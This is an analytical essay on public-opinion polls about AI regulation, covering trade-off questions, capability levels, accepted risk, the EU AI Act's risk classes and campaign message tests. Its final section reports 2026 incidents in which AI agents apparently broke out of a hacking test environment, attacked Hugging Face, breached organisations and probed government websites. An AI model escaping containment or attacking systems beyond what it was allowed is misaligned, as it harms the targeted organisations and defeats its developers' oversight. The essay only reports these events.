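A simpler way to introduce trade-offs is to add them to an ordinary survey question. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on how society should govern AI, reports such a survey in *AI Governance*. Forbes Tate Partners questioned 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents first rated the importance of 20 principles for a good future with AI, then saw the principles again with a trade-off attached, and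 finally chose between competing positions.

Mentioning drawbacks hardly reduced support. Accountability for harm was still important to 87% of respondents "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86% still valued trust and verification when told that verification could slow innovation. Fathom calls this "the real test" of public priorities, but it was a fairly weak test. Most respondents would not bear the liability themselves and may see it as an advantage. Slower innovation would affect the public, but only in a vague way. Respondents could also still rate everything as important.

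The final step was harder, and the results were closer:

| Option A | Option B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that work keeps its meaning and provides security | Leave it to market forces | 66% to 23% |
| Actively support workers | Let the market adapt | 59% to 32% |
| Share decisions about AI | Leave decisions to companies | 53% to 35% |
| Build public AI infrastructure | Rely on private companies | 50% to 37% |
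| Coordinate internationally on AGI | Keep full US control | 49% to 41% |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. When asked without mention of a trade-off, 83% of respondents supported slowing its development until people understood the risks better. Only 47% supported international cooperation, and this fell to 34% when respondents were told that the United States would have to give up some control. Much of the support for a slowdown may therefore depend on people not having considered how countries would organise it.

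The 34% seems to conflict with the 49% who chose coordination over full American control. The question format could plausibly explain the difference, since someone lukewarm about coordination may withhold support in one question but still prefer it to full American control in the other. Neither figure shows that most Americans reject international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents were also evenly divided, and Fathom found that Republicans were the only group to favour national control, which suggests that opposing preferences partly cancel out.

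The comparison most relevant to pre-deployment testing was about children's safety. Fathom reports that 90% of respondents rated child safety as very important, but that the public was divided between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster launches with continued monitoring. Required review had easily beaten voluntary review in AIPI's forced choice, but the voluntary option promised no monitoring after release. People may support testing before release much less strongly when the alternative also offers some protection. Staged release would combine the two approaches, so it might appeal to both groups.

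## Preferences by level of AI capability and by accepted risk

Pollsters often ask what people want done about AI, but they rarely ask the same question about AI systems of different capability. Public First, a British polling firm, made an early start in 2023. In its report, Dupont (2023) distinguishes three levels of AI and suggests how governments should respond to each:

| Level | What it can do | Suggested response |
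|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Write short texts, but lose coherence in long ones | Study the effects after release, then regulate to offset harms |
| Advanced AI | Most advanced tasks that humans can do | Require a licence to develop models, with strict cybersecurity |
| Superintelligent AI | Create and deploy new technologies on its own | Extreme caution, possibly a ban |

These responses are Dupont's own. Public First did not ask respondents to match rules to levels, so the table is not evidence that the British public wants a licence for one kind of AI and a ban on another.

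### What Public First asked

Most of the results come from two online surveys of about 2,000 UK adults each, in August and September 2023. Respondents said which concerns about AI they had heard of, then rated each risk from 0 to 10 for how likely it was in the next thirty years and then for how dangerous it would be if it happened. The only concern that a majority had heard of was fake photos and videos that look real, which respondents also rated as the most likely. Awareness of AI-designed biological weapons was fairly low, but respondents rated them as the most dangerous.

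Respondents rate danger assuming that the harm has already happened, so the rating measures severity. They can give a biological weapon a 10 without expecting one or having an opinion on how to prevent it.

Perceived danger also did not simply rise with capability. When respondents rated a list of technologies, they considered an autonomous military drone more dangerous than a computer program much more intelligent than a human. The drone is much less capable, but it is easier to imagine it killing someone. Respondents did not dismiss the program as fantasy, since 65% thought it was possible, compared with 17% for a time machine.

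Public First came closest to asking about triggers for action. It described possible warning signs, such as long-term planning, robots as dexterous as humans and attacks by autonomous weapons, and asked respondents how likely each was and how much it would worry them. Respondents thought open aggression was the least likely but said it would worry them much more than the other signs. Public First did not ask what the government should do if one of these signs appeared.

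The policy questions treated AI as a single technology, so the polling can't show whether Britons would have wanted stricter rules for more capable systems. After reading a list of benefits and risks, 53% wanted strict regulation even if it slowed down the benefits, and 3% wanted no new regulation. In an earlier poll, 62% supported a new regulator for AI models. But Britons didn't consider regulation urgent when asked to choose three issues on which politicians should do more. Only 4% picked regulating new technologies such as AI, while 50% picked hospital waiting lists.

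### Expert-level and superhuman AI

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with extreme risks, commissioned a survey that did ask about two levels of AI capability. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that expert-level AI can pursue complex goals on its own and perform as well as skilled human experts, for example by diagnosing patients or running a research project. They also read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and could improve itself.

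For each level, respondents rated reasons for and against development and said how development should proceed. Bryson Gillette calls respondents "not bought in" if they chose "never" or wanted proof of safety first, "bought in" if they wanted development to follow normal business processes or go as fast as possible, and "ambiguous" if they fell in between.

| How should it be developed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
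|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Normal business processes, or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

The total for the two cautious answers rose 7 points, from 57% for expert-level AI to 64% for superhuman AI. The share who said "never" rose 13 points, because some people who would have accepted expert-level AI with proof of safety did not want superhuman AI at all. Support for going ahead hardly changed.

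The same people answered both questions, and 18% of those who were not bought in on superhuman AI had been ambiguous or bought in on expert-level AI. That is about 12% of all adults (0.18 × 64%). The cautious group grew by only 7 points, so at least 4% of adults must have left it because they were less cautious or less sure about the more powerful system. Some may have found the larger benefits worth the risk, and others may have answered carelessly. With this much switching, the margin of error on the 7-point rise is about 2 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

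The descriptions of the two levels differed in more than capability. Respondents read that expert-level AI had "many benefits" and "significant risks", while superhuman AI had "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". They also read that many researchers expect the move from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps only months or weeks. If everyone read about expert-level AI first, as the order of the report suggests, the escalation may also have made their answers about superhuman AI stricter. A pollster could separate these effects by using the same adjectives for both levels and varying the order.

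People who knew more about AI seem to have distinguished more sharply between the levels. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on whether they could tell which of 16 tasks AI can already do. The three published figures for high scorers on expert-level AI add up to 109%, so at least one is wrong. Changing the share who were not bought in from 71% to 62% would bring the total to 100% and also reproduce the national figure of 57%. The share for superhuman AI is 72%, so if 62% is correct, the share rose by about 10 points among high scorers, compared with 6 among moderate scorers and 4 among low scorers. With the published 71%, the rise among high scorers is only 1 point.

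### How the sponsor presented the results

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls the results a "clear mandate" for caution. FLI was not neutral, having led an open letter for a pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4, which Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* mentions. The FLI report's summary says only 5% support the status quo of "fast, unregulated development", but that is the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. Development through normal business processes arguably describes the status quo better, and including it raises the figure to 16 or 17%, still a small minority. The word "prohibition" in the title is fair for the 30% who never want superhuman AI, but the 34% who want proof of safety first might support building it later.

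FLI also reports that 73% of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development. About as many supported extensive testing before deployment, as with medicines, and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. Respondents judged each approach separately and could support several. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular option, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. These questions were about advanced AI in general, so the answers don't show whether people want more testing for superhuman systems than for expert-level ones.

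### Rules for today's systems and halts for later ones

Americans support safety rules for AI companies more widely than they support a halt. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards, close to the 89% who supported independent review in Verasight's survey. Support for stopping more capable AI varies much more:

- In a September 2026 poll by Public First for Politico, 48% of Americans said that development should pause to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports. Across all six countries in the poll, support for a pause ranged from 45 to 51%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.
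- Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters that month about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 58% opposed companies building it (Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).
- In a Data for Progress poll of over 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported and 25% opposed a bill that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules and permanently ban superintelligence. This comes from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

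A halt is a much harsher measure than a safety standard, so it should get less support at any level of capability. Lower support for a halt therefore doesn't mean that people worry less about powerful AI than about today's systems. A pollster can isolate the effect of capability only by asking about the same measure at each level.

The poll on the bill had the opposite problem, because it combined two levels of AI capability and two measures in one question. Someone who wanted a temporary pause but no permanent ban had to accept both or reject both. The 68% therefore does not estimate support for either part alone.

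None of these 2026 polls repeated the FLI survey's comparison of two levels of AI capability. The 58% opposition to superintelligent AI in 2026 does not necessarily mean that caution had declined from 64% in 2025, because the 2025 figure includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe, and some of them may not oppose companies building it.

The names of the capability levels also become dated. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a 2018 US survey in which Americans gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026. In the FLI survey, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and respondents could also say that it already existed. Those who chose that answer were judging what they took to be a current product, while others were judging a hypothetical one.

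### Australia's "4,000 times" safety gap

Surveys can also measure how strict people want rules to be by asking how much risk they would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He puts the risk of dying on a flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year, and says that expert forecasters consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier. Those forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%.

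Noetel doesn't show his calculation, but his comparison with five Dreamliners crashing every day suggests that he used expected deaths, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Working backwards from his figures:

- 4,000 × 150 = 600,000 expected deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day. That would fill five aircraft with about 330 people each.
- 600,000 × 74 years ≈ 44 million expected deaths between 2026 and 2100.
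- 44 million ÷ 0.02 = 2.2 billion deaths if the catastrophe happens.

The 2% estimate therefore produces Noetel's ratio if a catastrophe would kill about a quarter of humanity on average. He also says AI experts consider the risk 30,000 times higher than aviation's. With a probability of 12%, the same calculation gives an average of 2.8 billion deaths, or about a third of humanity. These averages could combine disasters that kill one person in ten with a smaller chance of extinction.

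Other reasonable comparisons give very different ratios:

| Comparison | AI's risk as a multiple of aviation's |
|---|---|
| One person's risk from AI in a year, against two flights in a year | About 1,100 |
| Expected deaths worldwide in a year | 4,000 |
| A 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, against one passenger's risk on one flight | 600,000 |

The last comparison is poor because it sets a danger to the whole world over 74 years against a danger to one person over a few hours. The other two are both defensible, so the exact figure of 4,000 means little. The gap is harder to dismiss, because AI would still cause about 20 times as many expected deaths as aviation if the chance of catastrophe were only 1 in 10,000. However, the AI figure is a forecast of something that has never happened, whereas the airline figure comes from recorded deaths.

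It is also doubtful that 94% of Australians had a risk of 1 in 30 million in mind. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying may be thinking of trained pilots, regular inspections and an official investigation after every crash. Similar safeguards are sensible things to want from AI regulation, but they don't set a numerical limit on risk.

### Whether respondents can use very small probabilities

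Other answers in the Australian survey suggest that many respondents were not using the numbers consistently. Half said they would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the other half would accept it, at least 44% of the sample (94 + 50 − 100) both wanted AI to be as safe as flying and would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe. By Noetel's apparent method, a 1% risk is about 2,000 times aviation's. The benefits might justify some of the difference, since the aviation question apparently offered none, but someone with a firm limit of 1 in 30 million would be unlikely to raise it this far.

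In the survey, 80% of respondents also supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. This is good evidence that Australians would wait a long time for safer AI, at least when they aren't told which medicines or products would be delayed. It is weaker evidence about what risk they accept, because 0.5% is still about 1,000 times the level for aviation on the same calculation.

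The Australian researchers seem aware of the problem. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* summarises their 2024 survey of 1,141 adults. In the discussion below it, someone apparently from the team doubted that most people, themselves included, could judge probabilities between 0.001% and 10%.

Surveys often prevent even careful respondents from giving a very small number. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for the likelihood of extinction on a slider that started at zero and moved in steps of 1%. The smallest nonzero risk anyone could record was therefore 300,000 times Noetel's figure for a flight, and an untouched slider gave the same value as a deliberate answer of zero. Bryson Gillette reported likelihoods in bands of about 20 percentage points, which put one in a million in the same band as one in five.

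Specialists don't agree on a number either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a government that promised to keep the risk below the experts' estimate would have to decide which average to use.

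Researchers could randomly vary the size of a risk to test whether it matters to respondents. Half the sample might consider a ten-year delay that reduces the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and the other half one that reduces it from 0.05% to 0.005%. Both delays reduce the risk by nine tenths, but the first prevents 100 times as many expected deaths. If support were the same in both groups, researchers could tell that people want less risk, but not how much risk they accept.

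### When experts would act

Companies and governments can also agree to act when a model reaches a certain capability, so they don't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about such triggers in September and October 2024. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

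Schuett and colleagues defined a capability threshold by what a model can do and which safeguards would be adequate. A red line, in their terms, is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The experts' average agreement with different uses of these triggers was:

| What the trigger should help decide | Capability threshold | Red line |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to add safeguards | 1.21 | – |
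| Whether to release the model | 0.79 | – |
| Whether to withdraw or shut down a released model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Whether to pause development | 0.50 | 0.93 |

On average, the experts favoured a graduated response. They agreed most that a capable model needs more safeguards, which could include access restrictions. They agreed least that reaching a capability threshold should help decide whether to pause development, but their support for a pause rose to 0.83 when a company had passed a threshold and could not provide adequate safeguards, and to 1.27 when a model had crossed a red line. They also wanted companies to check whether thresholds had been exceeded, both before release (1.46) and after it (1.04).

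The format probably encouraged this pattern. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. Asking people whether they agree with a long list of reasonable statements also invites acquiescence bias, though the experts firmly rejected some, such as the proposal to let AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43).

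A separate public consultation drew 45 participants. They had to find the OECD's website and write out their views, and at least three had also taken the expert survey, so they can't stand in for a sample of the public. Nineteen mentioned thresholds based on capabilities, 14 mentioned how a system is used and how many people it reaches, and 11 mentioned a system's ability to act on its own. For systems that pass a threshold, 15 suggested continuous monitoring and testing, and five suggested independent evaluation through licensing or certification.

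The experts were neutral (−0.02) on basing limits on the risks the public accepts in everyday activities such as driving. They mildly favoured borrowing limits from other industries (0.61), as Noetel does with aviation, but also had reservations about whether those limits suit AI (0.82). Their caution seems justified, given how inconsistently Australians used small probabilities. Researchers could still ask the public which capabilities should trigger a test or a halt, because that question doesn't require probabilities.

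### Steps, a jump or a ceiling

Public preferences could change with capability in several ways. In this invented example, a pollster asks the same people whether they support one particular rule for each kind of AI:

| Pattern | Today's systems | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Jump at one level | 40% | 43% | 75% |
| High from the start | 88% | 90% | 91% |

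The last pattern may reflect a ceiling effect, where answers are so close to the top of the scale that they have little room to rise. Respondents who strongly support testing today's chatbots can't indicate on the same scale that they want superhuman AI tested much more thoroughly. A pollster might then wrongly conclude that they don't care how capable the AI is.

Ceiling effects are likely for general safety measures. If 89% already support independent review, a more alarming description can raise support by at most 11 points. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Expert ratings in the threshold survey had the same problem for some statements, such as outside verification, where the mean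 was already 1.56 out of 2.

Survey figures on stopping AI don't reliably show that opposition rises steadily with capability. In September 2026, 48% of Americans wanted a pause. In a different year, 57% were not bought in on expert-level AI and 64% were not bought in on superhuman AI. The pause figure also comes from a different question, which let respondents choose "don't know". If the 64% is replaced with the 58% who opposed superintelligent AI in 2026, the difference between the last two figures shrinks from seven points to one.

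The FLI survey is the only one in which the same people answered the same question about two capability levels, and their preferences were moderately stricter for the higher level. The odds of choosing "never", the strictest answer, about doubled (from 17:83 to 30:70), while the odds of choosing either cautious answer rose by about a third. A survey offering only "support" and "oppose" could have missed much of this change. Adding stricter options, or asking how long people would wait for a test, would let respondents who already support regulation ask for more of it.

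The survey did not include today's systems, so support could still jump between current AI and expert-level AI. This range matters most for policy because governments are now deciding which models to test and whose access to restrict. Support for testing and independent review is most likely high from current AI onward. Support for halting development appears to rise modestly between expert-level and superhuman AI, though part of that rise may be due to the stronger adjectives used to describe superhuman AI.

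## Changing the harm in the question: job loss, EU risk classes and extinction

The survey on expert-level and superhuman AI changed what the system could do, and preferences became moderately stricter. Researchers can also change how people use the AI or whom it hurts while asking much the same question. Studies that varied job losses, legal risk classes and campaign messages give less support than one might expect to the idea that people want stricter rules as the harm gets worse.

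### Job losses, profits and new jobs

In *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, an article for Social Europe (2026), a progressive online magazine, Stefano Sacchi and Gregorio Buzzelli report a survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. Respondents said how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers in three situations:

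- Jobs disappear and firms make no extra profit.
- Jobs disappear and firms make higher profits.
- Jobs disappear, but new jobs appear as well.

On average, support for strict regulation was highest in the first situation, lower in the second and lowest in the third. Respondents seem to have been more tolerant when somebody benefited, although higher profits might have been expected to make them angrier, since owners gain while workers lose. They may also have wondered why a firm would replace its staff for no profit, and concluded that a strict rule against doing so would have no downside.

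The harm is milder only in the third situation, where fewer people end up without work. In the other two, workers lose just as much and only the benefit to firms changes. The study therefore shows that preferences depend on both the damage a technology does and what people expect society to gain from it.

Sacchi and Buzzelli found that left-leaning respondents wanted stricter rules than right-leaning ones. Ideology predicted preferences better than any other personal characteristic they examined, but they say the situation mattered at least as much. When the situation included new jobs, the predicted preference fell below the threshold for "moderate" regulation in every ideological group except the left, which stayed just above it. In the seven-country conjoint experiment, by contrast, left and right had similar preferences for safety over innovation. Left and right have long argued about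 restricting employers, as rules about replacing workers do, whereas both can easily favour "safety".

Support for strict workplace rules was strongest in Britain and the United States and tended to be lower in South Korea, Denmark and Norway. Sacchi and Buzzelli suggest that people accept looser rules where unemployment insurance is generous. If so, the same scenario describes a smaller harm in Denmark than in the United States, because a Dane who loses a job keeps more of their income. Eleven countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

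The strength of the results is hard to judge because Sacchi and Buzzelli rank the three situations without stating effect sizes and do not explain whether each respondent judged one situation or all three. If everyone judged all three, the contrast between them may have exaggerated the differences. They also give two dates for the survey, spring 2024 and "between 2024 and 2025". Copenhagen Business School's *Grand challenges and public opinion* (2024) mentions preliminary results from ten countries in May 2024, so the researchers may have surveyed the eleventh country later.

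However, job losses also mattered in Ehret's randomised experiment on which algorithms to ban.

### Whether the public shares the EU's risk classes

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, has three basic classes of risk:

| Class | Legal consequence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Voluntary standards | Summarising books; helping programmers write code |
| High risk | Mandatory requirements, such as risk management and human oversight | Grading exams; deciding who gets promoted |
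| Unacceptable risk | Prohibition | Inferring students' emotions in class; predicting from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime |

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed several of the obligations for high-risk systems, as Social Europe notes, but the classes remain.

*Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether laypeople would judge AI systems in a similar way to the Act. The researchers analysed answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States, recruited through online panels. They wrote one-line descriptions of 48 AI systems, without mentioning the legal class, and showed each participant four at random, so about 118 people judged each system. Participants rated each system's risk to 13 rights and values, from 0 ("no risk at all") to 6 ("extreme risk"), then said whether the system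 should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated.

The ratings rose only slightly with the legal class. The table shows the change in average risk for some of the rights and values. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

| Risk to … | From minimal to high risk | From high to unacceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | +0.40 | +0.27 |
| Equal treatment | +0.45 | +0.20* |
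| Safety | +0.37 | +0.10* |
| Health | +0.33 | −0.02* |
| Democracy | +0.23* | +0.27 |
| Data protection | +0.16* | +0.19* |
| Intellectual property | −0.03* | +0.17* |

Ratings rose reliably from minimal to high risk for nine of the 13 rights and values, but from high to unacceptable risk for only three. Participants clearly distinguished all three classes only for liberty. Lima and colleagues argue that people who agreed with the Act would have rated prohibited systems about 6 and minimal-risk systems no more than 2, a gap of at least four points, but the largest gap they found was 0.67.

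Opinions about regulation varied even less. Most participants wanted regulation "in some way" for systems in every class, including those that summarise books or answer emails. They were slightly more willing to ban the systems that the Act prohibits, but only about one in four wanted to ban even the most unpopular ones. The public was therefore stricter than the law about harmless-looking systems and more lenient about the most dangerous ones.

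Lima and colleagues suggest that people want minimum standards for all AI. The results of a 2020 European Commission consultation are consistent with this, since 39% of citizens agreed that mandatory requirements should apply only to high-risk systems, compared with 55% of businesses. But the citizen sample was small (406 people) and self-selected.

The answer options may have hidden larger differences. Regulation "in some way" could mean a label on AI-generated text or a licence that takes two years to obtain. A participant who wanted the label for a book summariser and the licence for an exam grader would have given the same answer for both. Lima and colleagues collected some evidence on this by asking how important ten of the Act's requirements were for the last system each participant saw. Average importance ranged only from 4.05 for human oversight to 4.58 for accuracy, robustness and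 safety, and it hardly depended on the system's risk class. However, participants could rate a requirement as important without having to accept any drawback.

The risk questions could have raised support for regulation too. Participants first rated how much risk a system posed to, for instance, their access to a fair trial. Someone who had never thought of a book summariser as a legal threat might have suspected there was a reason for the question. Others may have had no opinion and picked the middle of the scale, which was labelled "moderate risk".

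A legal class is also only a rough measure of how bad a harm is. The Act treats a police system that estimates who may become a victim of crime as high-risk, but prohibits one that uses personality to estimate who may commit a crime. A layperson given one line of description for each could reasonably see little difference. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have pictured very different applications of the same system. The study shows that people don't reproduce the lawyers' classification, but they may still care how harmful a system is.

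Policymakers also cannot learn much about frontier models from the study. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could pose risks to society as a whole, and Lima and colleagues did not ask about those.

### Why extinction was the weakest campaign message

Campaigners compare harms for a different reason, which is to learn which ones will get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, which includes human extinction.

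The researchers used best-worst scaling to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages each time. Respondents saw each of the 18 messages 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18). A message gains points when people pick it as most compelling and loses points when they pick it as least compelling, so a score near zero means that both happened about equally often.

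Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so Trippenbach and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write in their abstract that it was the weakest theme "across all demographics".

The scores measure how strong the messages are relative to one another, not how many people would act on them. Suppose one respondent would sign a petition on any of the six themes and another would never sign one. If both find the jobs messages most compelling and the extinction messages least, their answers look the same. One message has to score lowest, even if it would lead thousands of people to act.

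The test also didn't measure what people think the government should do. A person can tell a pollster in a few seconds that they support a ban on superintelligent AI. Contacting a representative takes longer, and even someone who favours strict rules against AI that could kill everyone may doubt that doing so, or signing a petition, would make a difference. Support for a measure can therefore be high even when hardly anyone takes political action over the harm it addresses.

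Trippenbach and colleagues cite various polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. Although the three worries are about equally common, messages about jobs motivated people much more than messages about existential risk. Messages about jobs may still have a weakness, because participants in focus groups cared about employment but rarely connected it to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

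Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday harms will lead to rules, such as mandatory pre-deployment testing, that also reduce catastrophic risks. This could happen only if lawmakers design the tests broadly, because a test of how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager would not reveal whether the chatbot can help make a virus. The researchers concede that such campaigns could produce age limits and little else.

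They also have a stake in the result. They work for campaign and advocacy organisations, and one of these, the Seismic Foundation, had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes. But they take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to find that people would ignore it.

### Severity, probability, closeness and vividness

Extinction is much more severe than losing a job. It also seems less likely to most people, further from their own lives and harder to picture. The message test changed all four of these at once, so it can't show which of them made the extinction messages weak.

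Perceived probability could explain much of the difference between scenarios. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that AI will take their job and rate that harm at 10 on their own scale, which gives an expected harm of 5. The same person might put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and rate it at 300, for an expected harm of 3. They could sensibly want more done about jobs while believing that the catastrophe would be 30 times worse. American voters in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly rated existential risks as less likely than economic ones but far more damaging.

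Few people are likely to do this calculation, and the scores for weapons of mass destruction suggest that something else mattered too. Both themes involve mass death, but people know from history what such weapons do. The researchers also suspect that worries about global security made the messages about weapons more effective. Those messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

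A harm can feel close to people without affecting them personally. The messages about jobs and children worked best on people over 65 with adult children, and many people in this group have presumably retired. Among people without children, the messages about children were the second most effective. These respondents were probably thinking more about relatives or society than about themselves. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* similarly reports widespread fear about AI's effect on jobs and society, but somewhat less concern about people's own jobs.

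In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) argue that self-interest and concern for society probably both shape what people want from regulation. Matthias Haslberger, a researcher quoted in the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, calls self-interest "a powerful motivation" but says people consider other factors too. Pollsters who want to measure how closely job loss would affect respondents should therefore ask separately about the respondent's own job, their family's jobs and jobs in general.

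Vividness, or how easily a person can picture a harm, affects how likely the harm seems. Li and colleagues suspected that their concrete stories about chatbots made failures seem more likely. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this effect with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They point out that Google searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, the former sharply, after news reports about the death of a 16-year-old. The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023 had little effect on searches for "AI extinction". But besides being vivid, the death had actually happened and was close to many parents' fears, so the search data can't isolate the effect of vividness either.

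One result suggests that vividness alone is not enough. The message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme, which was about zero without it. A single message is weak evidence, and some respondents may have found it odd.

A more serious threat can even make people want fewer restrictions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. Support for the weapons was 41% when researchers presented them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when they presented them as more effective and as protection for American soldiers. Support also increased when respondents read that other countries or violent groups were developing such weapons, which made the world more dangerous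 but also made the weapons look like a defence.

The same could happen with access to frontier models. People who read that criminals might use a model to attack hospitals may want fewer people to have it. If they read that a hostile country already has a similar model, they may want more hospitals to have it for defense. Both scenarios are about cyberattacks, and the second is arguably worse.

### Keeping the policy question the same

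None of these studies put one policy question to people who had read about a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of control. That comparison would be fairly easy to run. In this invented example, each respondent sees one version of the text, and a computer chooses each detail in brackets at random:

> Experts believe there is a [1 in 100 / 1 in 10] chance that, within five years of its release, a new AI model will cause the deaths of about [100 / 100,000] people in [your country / a distant country]. This would happen because [criminals use it to shut down hospital computers / terrorists use it to make a virus / it escapes its developers' control]. How long should the law delay its release so that an independent body can test it? (Not at all, one month, six months, two years, for as long as the tests take)

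The text has 24 versions (2 × 2 × 2 × 3). The death toll and the probability vary independently of the threat, so the researcher can see whether a virus leads to stricter answers than an equally deadly and equally likely cyberattack. Asking about the length of the delay also makes a ceiling effect less likely.

With 2,400 respondents, 800 would read about each threat. The margin of error for the difference between two threats, such as in the share who want a delay of at least six months, would be about 5 percentage points. It would be about 4 points for the effect of severity, probability or closeness, because each divides the sample in half. Testing whether severity matters more when the harm is close to home requires comparing two differences, which raises the margin to about 8 points.

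Respondents might not accept the stated probabilities. Someone who thinks loss of control is impossible will not change their mind because they read in a survey that the chance is 1 in 10. The researcher should therefore ask afterwards how likely each respondent thought the harm was. The researcher could also vary vividness by giving a random half of the sample an extra sentence about one victim. This would double the number of versions to 48 without requiring more respondents for the main comparisons.

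If answers still differed between equally deadly and equally likely threats, the reason could be that people expect a test to achieve more against one threat than another. Gallego and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the popularity of agreements on personal data. In the case of testing, respondents may trust an independent body to find out whether a model can help make a virus, but not whether it will escape control. They might then support a shorter delay for the threat that frightens them more, or reject testing because they never want the model released.

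## Polls after AI agents attacked real systems in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, poll questions about AI attacking computers on its own mostly described a hypothetical threat. Then AI agents broke into real companies, and the story was in the news for months. Polls from that autumn help test whether people want stricter rules once a threat becomes real. They show strong demand for safety rules, but much of that demand existed before the attacks.

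### The attacks and the disclosures

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies share AI models and data. Its systems were attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had broken out of an environment used to test their hacking skills. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests. On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

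In September, NDTV reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development. Around 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. On 29 September, President Trump announced an accord with technology executives. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), the executives agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, in place of new federal rules.

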